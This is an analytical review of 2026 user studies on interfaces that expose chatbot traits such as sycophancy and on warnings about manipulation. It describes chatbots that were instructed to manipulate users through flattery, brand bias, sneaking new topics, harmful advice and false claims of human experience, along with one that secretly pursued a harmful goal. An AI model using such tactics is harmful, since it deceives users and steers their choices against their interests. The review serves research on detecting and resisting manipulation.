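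These errors are large. Someone who picked a whole number at random on every scale would have an error of about 0.6 if all the trait scores were zero, and a larger error otherwise. So the participants did not clearly do better than random guessing. After the chat, they placed a trait on the correct side of zero only about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores may partly explain this, since a trait score of zero doesn't reliably mean that the chatbot is neutral.

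This result isn't directly comparable to the one from 2025, which looks better because people's predictions correlated with the scores on every trait. Each person in 2025 had written a different prompt. In 2026, everyone who met the same persona had read the same prompt, so participants couldn't get credit for knowing that their chatbot was more empathetic than someone else's.

Errors measured against the same initial score were also higher after the chat than before it, by 0.06 for the assistant and 0.08 for the role-play persona. Karny and colleagues conclude that ten minutes of conversation made people's calibration worse, though they report no significance test for the increase.

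This measure would count against anyone who correctly noticed a change and moved their rating away from the initial score. If many people had done so, their ratings should have been closer to the final score than to the initial one, but they were closer to the initial score. This doesn't prove that people missed the changes, because a single message can move the scores a long way, which may make the final score harder to match than a steadier one.

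The role-play persona was harder to judge both before the chat (p = .007) and after it (p = .019, compared with the average). Karny and colleagues attribute this partly to how much its traits changed. In their simulated conversations, a message changed the role-play persona's scores by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.23 for the assistant (p = .025).

A difference that small is unlikely to explain much, and the average of the changes the researchers list for each pole of each trait is 0.29 for both personas. Changes during a chat also can't explain why people misjudged the role-play persona more before they had sent it any messages. Its prompt seems a more likely cause, because people who read that a chatbot will play any character have little basis for predicting how romantic or toxic it will be.

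### What the displays added

In the second chat, people with a display had lower errors on all four measures. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread among individuals. A negative number means the first group named in the column had a lower error.

| Ratings and reference point | Either display against none | Turn-by-turn against static |
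|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, initial score | −0.49 (p < .001) | not significant |
| After the chat, initial score | −0.34 (p = .013) | not significant |
| After the chat, final score | −0.35 (p = .009) | not significant |
| After the chat, average score | −0.36 (p = .008) | −0.32 (p = .037) |

Karny and colleagues call the gains from having a display modest. With a d of 0.36, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a lower error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the display had no effect. For the ratings before the chat, where d was 0.49, the figure is about 64 percent.

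We can also convert the gains to points on the rating scale, which runs from −10 to +10. The statistics from the first chat imply that individual errors had a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the spread was similar in the second chat, a d of 0.36 is a reduction of about 0.06, or 0.6 points on the scale. Someone who was typically off by 6.5 points without a display would be off by about 6 with one. The gain before the chat is roughly 0.8 points, and the turn-by-turn display's advantage over the static one is about 0.5 points.

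The gain before the chat is the largest and the best supported. It is also the easiest to explain, because the participants who showed it could see a chart of the initial scores beside the form. Both display groups had the same chart at that stage, so they should have done equally well, and the reported statistics imply that they very nearly did.

The evidence that the static display helped people after the chat is weaker than the revised abstract suggests. Karny and colleagues write there that both displays improved anticipation and evaluation, but the comparison behind this claim pools the two display groups. Measured against the average score, the pooled gain was 0.36 standard deviations, and the turn-by-turn group did 0.32 better than the static group. This puts the turn-by-turn display about half a standard deviation ahead of no display, and the static display only about 0.2 ahead. With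 just over 80 people in each group, a difference of 0.2 could easily be noise.

This would make sense if a chart of the system prompt becomes less useful as a conversation moves away from its starting point. But the evidence for a real difference between the two displays is thin. Karny and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and argue that it needs no correction for multiple tests. However, they made it on four measures, and three of them could have shown a difference (all but the ratings made before the chat). A strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below about .017. The result was .037, or .018 after adjusting for how well each person had done in the first chat. The strict correction is somewhat too harsh, because all three measures use the same ratings and so overlap a good deal. The turn-by-turn display probably does have some advantage, but a replication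 could plausibly fail to find it.

It is also unclear how the turn-by-turn display helped. The researchers reasoned that people who followed the chatbot's changes closely would match the final score better, but the two display groups didn't differ significantly on that measure. Copying the chart doesn't fully explain the result either. The form for the second ratings appeared within the chat interface, so the latest chart was probably still on screen, but the ratings of anyone who copied it would have been closest to the final score. People may instead have formed a rough overall impression from watching the chart change. Or the turn-by-turn display may have helped people match the final score by an amount too small to detect, since a study with groups of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations.

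Neither display made people better at placing a trait on the correct side of zero (p = .67). The error can fall anyway, because a rating can move closer to the chatbot's score while staying on the wrong side of zero. Suppose a chatbot scores −0.1 on honesty, which is slightly sycophantic. Without a display, the woman rates it +8, and with one she rates it +2. Her error on that trait falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but she still calls the chatbot honest. Karny and colleagues therefore say that the displays improved people's sense of how strong a trait was, but not of which pole it was on. A person who wants to know whether her companion is flattering her needs to know the pole at least as much as the strength.

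In his interview with MIT Media Lab, Pataranutaporn described the results more generously, saying that people who see how the scores drift become "significantly better at recognizing and anticipating changes in AI behavior". Participants did improve on both sets of ratings, but they rated the level of each trait, not how it changed. The researchers compared the ratings made before the chat only with the initial score, so participants never had to predict how a trait would change. Pataranutaporn also said that this is still a very young area of research.

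### Where the gains were concentrated

Measured against the average score, a display after the chat mainly helped people who talked to the role-play persona, and the difference between personas was statistically significant (p = .024). Karny and colleagues argue that a display helps most where the chatbot is hardest to read, which would favour using it on companion and role-play platforms.

The result is encouraging for the woman with the bakery plan, whose companion is more like a character than an office assistant, but less so for the many people who use a chatbot as a plain assistant. Assistant users may still have benefited, since the test showed only that the benefit differed between personas. The two personas' prompts differed in formality, obedience and willingness to play characters, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Each persona was also a single prompt, and other role-play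 prompts might give different results.

The short chats are another limitation. In the 2025 study, ten minutes was enough for eight or nine messages, and these chats were probably about as long. Karny and colleagues point out that the riskiest conversations, such as those with AI companions, can last days or weeks and hundreds of turns. They suggest that a turn-by-turn display might help more in such conversations, or help differently. More drift would leave a static chart further out of date, but a user would also have to keep checking the turn-by-turn display long after it stopped being new.

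### Confidence and trust

Before the first chat and after the second, participants used seven-point scales to rate how well they could predict the model, how well they could predict negative behaviour, and how much they trusted the model. Among people who never had a display, ratings of their own predictive ability rose by 0.41 points (p = .046) and trust rose by 0.27 (p = .014). People with a display showed no such increase.

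Karny and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the displays reduce overconfidence. People without a chart held two chats, got no feedback on the accuracy of their ratings, and came away feeling more capable at the task, while people with a chart could see that a chatbot was different from what they had assumed. This explanation is plausible, and Hong and Roth's volunteers also became more confident while gaining almost nothing in accuracy.

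The statistical evidence for this is limited. The increase in confidence without a display was barely significant, and the researchers don't report a test of whether it differed from the change in the other groups, as with Buçinca and colleagues' results on need for cognition. The display groups also had their lesson on the chart before they first rated their confidence. If some of them already expected the chart to help and rated themselves higher as a result, their confidence had less room to grow.

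The results for trust are also hard to reconcile with those of 2025. In that study, people with a display finished with more trust than people without one, while in 2026 trust rose significantly only in the group without a display. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the first result compares groups at the end and the second compares one group with itself over time. The chatbots also differed, because people had written their own in 2025. Neither study gives firm grounds for predicting how a display would affect people's trust in a commercial chatbot.

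### How people used the two displays

Participants found both displays reasonably easy to use. On a standard questionnaire with scales from −3 to +3, the static display averaged 0.94 for practical qualities such as efficiency and clarity, and the turn-by-turn display averaged 0.80. Both scores are above average against the questionnaire's benchmarks for other products. People rated the static display as clearer (1.15 against 0.60, p = .044) and the turn-by-turn display as more innovative (p = .028). Because the questionnaire has eight items, one or both differences could be due to chance, though it is plausible that a static chart is easier to follow than one that changes.

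The drift panel's average helpfulness rating was 4.96 out of 7. This is significantly above the midpoint of 4, but modest given that the panel is the only part of the interface that shows a trait's whole history.

The two displays differed most clearly in how much people reported using them. People with the turn-by-turn display reported checking it more often than people with the static one (d = 0.68, p < .0001) and relying on it more when they rated the chatbot after the chat (d = 0.46, p = .004). Both differences are larger than the turn-by-turn display's advantage in calibration, so some of that advantage may have come from people consulting the chart more when they filled in the form, rather than understanding the chatbot better.

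## What the May 2026 result does and does not measure

Karny and colleagues showed people a chart of trait scores, then compared their ratings with trait scores. Participants could have lowered their calibration error just by reading the chart, even if the scores didn't match the chatbot's behavior. A lower error is evidence of better prediction only if participants did more than read the chart and the scores describe how the chatbot behaves.

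### Reading off the answer

The problem is clearest in the ratings before the chat, because the chart beside the form showed the same scores that the researchers used as the reference. Karny and colleagues largely accept this. They call the anticipation task mainly a comprehension check, which is a reasonable use, since a display that people can't read won't help them. But they still list improved anticipation among the findings in the abstract, and they argue in the discussion that people who anticipate a model more accurately are better placed to foresee unsafe replies, a claim that a comprehension check can't support.

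Karny and colleagues have a better case that people did not simply read their ratings after the chat off the sunburst. It never showed the average over a whole conversation, so people had to combine what they had seen over ten minutes.

The drift panel weakens that answer because it keeps a dot for every turn. A person could display each of the six traits, see where its dots cluster, and enter that position on the form. She would be integrating across turns, but she could do it from the dots alone, without reading any of the replies.

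She could do this only if the panel was still visible when she gave her final ratings. It very probably was, although the paper only implies this. When the timer ran out after the second chat, the rating form appeared in the chat area, while the charts were in a separate panel on the left, and the procedure includes no step that removes them. People with the turn-by-turn display also reported referring to it while they evaluated the model, although some may have meant that they remembered it. The researchers have published the interface's code, so someone could check.

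The gains are too small for most people in the display groups to have copied the chart. Anyone who copied it exactly before the chat would have had an error near zero, whereas the display groups improved by only about 0.08 from a typical error of about 0.6 without help. However, if one person in seven had entered the chart's values and everyone else had ignored it, the average error would have fallen by about the same amount. A small improvement by everybody would produce the same average, but a plot of individual errors could show the difference, because the copiers would cluster near zero.

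The results on poles also count against widespread copying. The turn-by-turn chart names each trait's pole, so anyone who copied the latest version would have placed every trait on the correct side of zero. But people with a display did no better at this than people without one.

People could also have benefited from the chart without copying it or learning anything about their chatbot. The form asked them to rate each trait's "activation level", and people without a chart couldn't know what level is usual. Suppose a companion's six scores all lie between −0.4 and +0.4. Someone who knows nothing about the companion and rates every trait 0 would be off by at most 0.4 on each, much less than the average participant's error in the first chat. People may learn from a chart with mostly short wedges to avoid the ends of the scale. This would explain why they became better at judging how strong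 a trait was but not which pole it was on.

A little evidence counts against this explanation. The display groups learned to read the chart before the first chat, and the lesson didn't help them in that chat. But a short lesson may not teach the scale as well as a live chart does. A cleaner test would give one group a chart of another chatbot's scores, labelled as such. If that group improved as much as the others, the benefit would have come from learning the scale.

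### P224 and the supportive chatbot

One participant, P224, rated a chatbot as fully empathetic. Its replies read as supportive, but its empathy score averaged −0.38 over the chat, which the display would show as 38 percent unempathetic.

The highest rating, +10, converts to 1, so P224's error on empathy was 1.38. Even if P224 had rated the other five traits perfectly, the total error would have been √(1.38² / 6), or about 0.56. That is higher than the 0.53 of P146, whom Karny and colleagues present as the low-error case. So whether P224 is a good or a poor judge of chatbots depends heavily on whether this chatbot really was unempathetic.

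Karny and colleagues chose activations over ratings of the text because, they argue, a classifier that reads replies can describe only what is in the text. They suggest that a model may already be putting the user's biases ahead of accuracy without any sign of this in its wording. They also distinguish a functional mental model, which covers what a system does, from a structural one, which covers how it works inside, and they want the display to support the structural kind. On this view, P224's case is a good argument for having a display, because supportive phrases are easy to produce and a gauge that always matched the reader's impression would be useless.

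There is also a good case for the reader, because a person who talks to a companion gets only its replies. If all of them were supportive, it is hard to say what was unempathetic about the chatbot's behaviour, which is what the display is supposed to help people foresee.

A language model read and filtered the replies used to build the empathy vector, so the vector summarises differences between texts that a reader had already sorted. The resulting score can still be more accurate than that reader, but when it disagrees this sharply with an ordinary reading of the replies, we can't assume that the score is right. Its zero point doesn't reliably mark neutral behaviour, and it comes from the last token of the user's message, so it may partly reflect how P224 wrote. These weaknesses could produce the disagreement seen here.

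Whether to trust the reader or the score probably depends on the trait. A reader is close to the best judge of empathy. She is much less reliable on sycophancy, because praise for the bakery plan reads the same whether or not the companion would have praised any plan it was shown. P224's case is therefore a weak reason to trust scores over readers in general, and an equally weak reason to ignore the sycophancy gauge.

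### What blind ratings would settle

Blind human ratings would resolve much of this. Several people would read each transcript and rate the six traits on the same scale, without seeing the scores or knowing which display the participant had. The study produced 492 conversations, two for each participant, so three raters per conversation would mean 1,476 readings, though a random sample would be enough to start.

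Suppose the raters gave P224's chatbot an average of +0.7 for empathy. P224 would then have been off by 0.3 and the score by 1.08. If they gave it −0.3 because they noticed a coldness that P224 had missed, the score would have been nearly right. If the raters disagreed widely about the same transcript, there might be no single correct rating.

The researchers could then recalculate everyone's error against these ratings. If the display groups still had lower error, the displays would have brought people closer to what the chatbots actually did. But a display could also have led someone to give up a correct impression of her chatbot because the chart showed something else. She would then understand the chatbot less well, but her calibration error would be lower, which counts as a success in the published results.

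Raters can't detect a tendency that doesn't show in the text, so a defender of the score could still say that P224's chatbot had an underlying lack of empathy. That claim can also be tested. If it is true, the chatbot's later replies, or its replies to a more demanding message, should be colder than those of a chatbot with a high empathy score. To test the sycophancy score, researchers could ask the model the same question twice, with the user favouring opposite answers, and check whether the model changes its answer more often when the score is high. If a score made no difference to any reply in tests like these, it is hard to see why a user should care about it.

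### Judging a conversation that is over

The turn-by-turn display had a significant advantage over the static display only in rating a conversation that had already ended. No participants had to predict the chatbot's next reply, judge a new persona after practising with the display, or manage without the display once they were used to it.

The chat without a display always came first. A third chat, with a new persona and no display, would have shown whether participants had learned something about chatbots or only how to use the display. It would probably have added about 15 minutes to a study that took about 35.

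The researchers could get somewhat closer to measuring prediction with the data they already have. They recorded trait scores after every user message in all three groups, so they could compare each person's rating before the chat with the average score during it. Nobody could have read that average off the screen when giving the rating, because the chat hadn't happened yet. The comparison would still test predictions of scores rather than replies, and each person would be predicting a different conversation, which her own messages helped shape.

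A test of the next reply would suit the turn-by-turn display especially well, because the chart can update before the chatbot replies. A participant would send a message, see the updated chart, and predict whether the next reply would be more flattering than the previous one. On a random half of the turns, the chart wouldn't update until after her guess. If she guessed better on the turns when the chart updated first, the display would have helped her predict, at least one turn ahead. Blind raters would have to decide which replies were more flattering, since using the sycophancy score would bring back the original problem.

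In the bakery example, a warning would be most useful at this moment. If the woman could tell from the chart that the next reply was likely to be flattery, she might discount it as she read it, rather than take an hour of praise at face value and only afterwards be able to describe the evening accurately.

### How much the statistics can support

The comparison between the two displays is imprecise. Judging by the reported test, the 95 percent confidence interval for the turn-by-turn display's advantage runs from about 0.02 to 0.63 standard deviations, which is between almost nothing and about one point on a rating scale that spans 20 points.

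Karny and colleagues repeated their main analyses in a second statistics program, with a slightly different method, and found the same pattern of significance. This makes a calculation error less likely, but not a chance result, because the data were the same. It also doesn't make up for the lack of pre-registration. Their earlier experiment can't serve as a replication, because participants there rated the traits only before anyone had seen a chart.

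The study also tested updates, history and cues together, so it can't show which of them produced the advantage. A much simpler interface might do as well. A line in the chat such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" could appear without the sunburst, and it could help by making people reread the last reply. Or the whole benefit might come from seeing the drift panel at the moment of rating, in which case the live updates would hardly matter. To find out, researchers would have to test the parts in separate groups. They would need about 150 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the two displays, and the effect of a single part may well be smaller.

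The evidence that displays restrain overconfidence is even weaker, because it comes from a 0.41-point rise in confidence within the group without a display, not from a comparison between groups. The reported figures imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Assuming a similar spread among people with a display, the difference between the groups wouldn't have been significant even if the display groups' average confidence hadn't changed (p ≈ .10). The same calculation for trust gives a p-value of about .04, which is barely significant.

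Karny and colleagues see support for their interpretation in a 2025 study of OnGoal, an interface that tracks a user's goals over a conversation with a language model. They report that people with an ordinary chat window were more likely to trust the model to remember the conversation than people with the goal displays. This resembles misplaced confidence. But the people with the ordinary window were also less confident when they reviewed their goals, which fits poorly with the idea that such a window makes people too sure of themselves. Keeping track of goals is also a different task from predicting how a model will behave.

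### From the experiment to an ordinary chat

Participants in all three groups had to click on each sentence of their chatbot's system prompt to unblur it, and then answer whether the AI was supposed to always obey the user. This was effectively a cognitive forcing function, so the study measured what a display adds for people who have just been made to read the prompt closely. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't see the prompt. A chart might help them more, because they have little other information, or less, because they wouldn't know why it looks as it does.

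The researchers also required everyone to use a laptop or desktop computer so that the interface would be easy to use. On a phone, the sunburst and the drift panel would have to cover the chat or sit behind a button, and a user would probably check them less. Even on a large screen, Karny and colleagues limited the display to six traits to avoid overwhelming people, so it misses some changes. The first change in the woman's companion, for example, was that it stopped asking practical questions. No wedge represents that, so she would see it only if it also moved the sycophancy score.

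Ten-minute chats are too short to show how people's attention changes over weeks. Users may stop looking at the display, as people do with many indicators that rarely require action. They may also come to depend on it and read the replies less critically because they assume the display would warn them. The heavier use of the turn-by-turn display in this study might be an early sign of either good use or dependence. Removing the display for one chat would help distinguish the two, because people who had come to depend on it should do worse than people who had never had one.

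The technique also requires access to the model's activations while it is running. This is why the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that they could run themselves and that was fast enough for live chat. Trait vectors are specific to the model they came from, so a different model needs new vectors, a new choice of layer and new validation. If a model's internals are not public, only the company that runs it, or someone the company gives access to, could do this work.

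Users would then depend on that company's honesty. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could subtly lower the sycophancy level on the display, which might lead users to take a reply as more factual than it is. The provider wouldn't have to falsify a reading, because it would choose the simulations that set the ends of the scale. If the companion's raw sycophancy score is 1.2 and the most extreme simulated score is 2, the chart shows 60 percent. If the company writes a more extreme prompt for that end of the scale and gets a score of 4, the chart shows 30 percent for the same companion.

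Pataranutaporn told MIT Media Lab in an interview that transparency tools could become as common as nutrition labels on food. An independent laboratory can measure the sugar in a food without the manufacturer's help, but outsiders can't compute a trait score for a closed model. They could instead collect the model's replies, have people rate them blind, and compare the ratings with what the display shows.

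## August 2026: warnings and cognitive forcing during live conversations

We can't tell from the May 2026 experiment whether cognitive forcing helps people judge a chatbot, with or without a display, because Karny and colleagues made every participant read the system prompt closely and commit to trait ratings before each chat. The instructions also told participants to "actively try to form a mental model" of the chatbot's behaviour.

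If the woman with the bakery plan had just committed to predicting that her companion would be honest, she might notice flattery sooner, or she might hold on to her prediction and overlook the evidence. Karny and colleagues describe two participants, one for each possibility. P229, who had the turn-by-turn display, expected a fairly empathetic chatbot but saw its empathy score swing from question to question. This participant's final rating was −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, close to the chatbot's average score of −0.46. P234, who had the static display, rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic after the chat, almost exactly as predicted beforehand, although the chatbot scored far on the honest side in 10 of 13 turns. The researchers picked these two for their unusually low and high errors, and P234 may have relied on the outdated chart rather than on the earlier prediction.

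In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave cognitive forcing steps to only some participants in a preregistered experiment on warnings about manipulation. They measured whether participants noticed the manipulation and whether they went along with it, but not whether they could predict the chatbot's behavior.

### A watchdog beside the chat

Participants used a GPT-4o chatbot first to plan a week in Paris, over 15 turns, and then to research the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation, over 13 turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user at five fixed turns in each task, with a different tactic each time, and to be helpful at the other 18 turns.

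After each planted tactic, the participant made a choice, and the researchers counted going along with the chatbot as compliance. In the Paris task, for example, the chatbot warmly described one hotel as "a boutique gem" and gave a nearby hotel a single plain sentence. The favoured hotel had a lower Google rating and a higher price, which participants could check through links. At eight of the ten planted turns, the choice was whether to accept or decline a suggestion. Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

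The researchers randomly divided 150 American adults into five groups of 30. One group chatted without help. A second group first read a briefing that defined the five tactics, and a third read the same briefing and then had to write an example of a manipulative message.

The other two groups had no briefing. A cartoon dog sat beside their chat and barked when the system detected one of the tactics. It showed the name of the suspected tactic and a question meant to make the user reconsider the exchange. One of these groups could dismiss the question. In the other, the chat stayed locked until the participant typed an answer, but any answer of any length would unlock it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues class both this required answer and the writing exercise as cognitive forcing.

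A second language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, triggered the barking. It read each user message and reply, so its warnings came after the reply. Unlike a trait score, the warnings depended only on the text, so people can check them by reading it. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of turns without knowing which contained planted tactics. Each found a tactic in 45 of the 51 turns where one had been planted and in 2 of the 99 others.

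The model was less reliable. For the two groups with the dog, it raised an average of about four alerts at turns with no planted tactic and missed about one turn that had a tactic. That makes roughly 13 alerts in 28 turns, and nearly a third of those alerts were probably false alarms.

### The warning worked best without a required answer

The table shows the share of steered choices in which people complied and the share of planted tactics they flagged. The p-values, adjusted for multiple comparisons, are for the difference in compliance between each group and the group without help.

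| Group | Complied | Adjusted p | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | – | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | .073 | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | .073 | 10.7% |
| Warning, dismissible | 53.7% | .004 | 4.3% |
| Warning, answer required | 63.0% | .147 | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced compliance. Half the people without help (15) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent (4) of those who got dismissible warnings. Among people whose warning required an answer, compliance did not differ significantly from compliance without help or with the dismissible warning (p = .194), although Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the warning with a required answer would protect people best.

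The preregistered main outcome was flagging, and the groups did not differ significantly on it (p = .059). The positive result is on compliance, a secondary outcome. Compliance was also preregistered and the result remains significant after the correction, so it is reasonable to take it seriously, but it needs a replication.

### What thirty people a group can show

The study is too small to show that forcing is useless. Compliance was about 9 points higher with the required answer than with the dismissible warning, with a 95 percent confidence interval, estimated from the reported averages and spreads, from about 1 point lower to 20 points higher. Compared with no help, compliance with the required answer was about 9 points lower, with an interval from 18 points lower to roughly no difference. So the required answer may have cancelled the warning's benefit or left it unchanged.

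Pooling the groups gives a somewhat firmer estimate. Compliance averaged 61 percent in the two groups with a forced step and 57 percent in the two with the same help but no forced step. The interval for this difference runs from about 3 points lower with forcing to 12 points higher. A large extra benefit from these two forced steps is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit or moderate harm remains possible.

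Lower compliance also doesn't always mean better judgement, because most of the choices had no clearly wrong answer. If the chatbot complimented someone's taste and then suggested a museum, declining counted as resistance, even if the museum was a good idea. People who found the dog alarming might have declined more of all kinds of suggestions. Participants also made choices at ordinary turns, so the researchers could check for this by comparing how often each group accepted harmless suggestions, but they don't report that comparison. The hotel choice is better evidence, because the favoured option was worse on both price and rating, but it is a single choice.

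Missing answers make the compliance rates somewhat uncertain. The last planted tactic in each task came at the final turn, and participants left 54 of those 300 choices blank. The researchers counted the blanks as refusals and don't say how many came from each group. Ten extra blanks in one group would lower its compliance by about 3 points.

### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

Across all five groups, 80 percent of participants flagged none of the planted tactics. The dismissible warning changed people's choices without making them flag more tactics, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes.

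But flagging may not be a good measure of recognition in the groups with the dog. The dog had already named a suspected tactic at most of the planted turns, so participants might have seen little point in flagging the same message again. The final survey is a better measure because everyone rated how present such tactics had been, from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present). The group with dismissible warnings gave the lowest average rating, 3.12, after about 13 alerts per person. The averages did not differ significantly between groups, but this low rating suggests that many people either disbelieved the warnings or didn't regard what they saw as manipulation.

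The next table breaks the results down by tactic.

| Tactic | What the chatbot did | Flagged | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Complimented the user, then made a suggestion | 4.0% | 77.0% |
| Claiming human experience | Claimed a memory, such as the smell of bread | 14.0% | 73.3% |
| Sneaking | Raised a new topic as if the user had asked about it | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Harmful advice | Suggested, for example, sharing client names | 2.0% | 60.0% |
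| Brand bias | Praised one option and barely described the other | about 7% | 29.3% |

(The flagging rate for brand bias follows from the group averages.)

People accepted 77 percent of the sycophantic suggestions, the highest compliance rate, and flagged few of them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe sycophancy as strongly shaping choices, but the experiment can't show that because nobody received the same suggestions without the compliments. People may have accepted them because they were sensible.

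A much larger experiment also suggests that people can recognize a chatbot's sycophancy without resisting its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified. Some participants saw no label, while others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added to this warning that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

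Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not detectably change how right people thought they were in the conflict or how willing they were to repair it. People felt just as understood and validated with the warnings as without them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be how sycophancy keeps influencing them.

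The gap is less clear than the paper's title implies. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals for this belief also include reductions of up to about 0.20, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. So the experiment rules out a large protective effect on the belief but not a small one.

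The banner stayed the same throughout the chat, while the dog reacted to particular messages and named a tactic. That may be why only the dog changed people's choices, but the choices were also very different, since it is easier to pick another hotel than to accept that you were wrong in a quarrel. The woman with the bakery plan is more like Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, because the flattery is about her own judgement and she would like it to be true.

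Some people also recognise sycophancy and want it, so a warning gives them no new reason to resist it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed six months of discussion in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies.

Other users in the forum devised their own tests. They compared ChatGPT's answers with other sources, reworded a question to see whether the answer changed, or asked about something they already knew. One user proposed deliberately weak business ideas and reported that ChatGPT endorsed them all. This test is closer to prediction than anything participants did in the watchdog experiment. The woman could describe a hopeless version of her bakery, guess whether the companion would object, and then check.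 But Noshin and colleagues collected accounts from people who chose to post, so nobody knows how well such tests work for users in general.

### Why forcing may not carry over to chat

Forced steps reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but they might do less in a conversation, partly because of when they occur. Buçinca and colleagues' "update" design made people answer before they saw any advice, whereas participants who had to answer the dog had already read the manipulative message. Writing an answer at that point might only help them find reasons to agree with the message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also raise this possibility and note that the group required to answer complied most with brand bias, but they did not test that difference.

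Repetition is another reason. People in this group had to answer about 13 questions in 28 turns, and because any text unlocked the chat, some may soon have typed anything just to continue. Security researchers have found that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, although varying how the warnings look slows this. The dog always looked and barked the same way, but its questions changed with the conversation.

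Interruptions also compete with whatever the person is doing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2016 brain-imaging study in which people ignored security messages more often when the messages interrupted a task than when they appeared at a quieter moment. A person comparing hotels in Paris must remember the options while writing to a dog about flattery. The researchers suggest that this leaves less attention for the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention or mental effort.

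Finally, most turns in a conversation need no scrutiny. Every meal in the earlier experiment required a decision, but 18 of the 28 turns in the watchdog experiment were ordinary help. A false alarm does little harm if the user can dismiss it, but if she has to write an answer each time, she may start to resent the accurate warnings too.

In another experiment from August 2026, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with six chatbots, each with a different obstacle in every turn. Participants also wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, all six obstacles increased workload, time and participants' feeling that the text was their own. On average, writing with each obstacle also took longer than writing without AI.

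Some participants met a requirement without doing the thinking it was meant to prompt. One chatbot rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, so one person padded requests with strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the model's earlier replies. A second chatbot hid its reply after 15 seconds, and a third showed its reply only while the user held down four keys. One participant said that when using these two, they became occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas.

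The results were better when the extra effort went into the writing itself. One chatbot answered only with questions, and people later remembered about twice as much of what they had written with it as with the ordinary chatbot. Another made people draft their own answer before it replied, much like the "update" design. It raised frustration least of the six, though it did not significantly improve memory. Forcing may therefore still help in a chat, but Chen and Gero measured people's memory of their own text, not their understanding of the chatbot. The exchanges also averaged only about two to six turns, so the study can't show what happens to a forced step in a long conversation.

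### One interruption instead of many

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, describe a newer chat interface that interrupts the user only once, at the start, with a mandatory notice about manipulation. It then labels manipulative messages as they appear. Users can choose to open an explanation that highlights the relevant words, names the tactic and describes the hidden aim it may serve.

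In an experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. When people had the interface, their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards that goal, and they rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical and reliable. The interface therefore improved both recognition and resistance. This may be because it showed the chatbot's aim as well as its tactic, which gives people a reason to discount everything the chatbot says. But the experiment compared the whole interface with none, so it can't show whether the mandatory notice mattered or the optional explanations would have been enough. Like the watchdog experiment, it measured how much the chatbot influenced users and didn't test whether they could predict its behaviour.

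While designing the interface, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version with a panel beside the chat that kept a running list of every tactic detected. People rarely used the panel and found the amount of information overwhelming, but they noticed the short labels under individual messages. The researchers removed the panel. Trait displays may have the same problem, because they also sit beside the chat and keep a history of the conversation. Participants in Karny and colleagues' study did consult their trait display, but they had been told to watch for changes and had already rated the same traits three times before the second chat ended.
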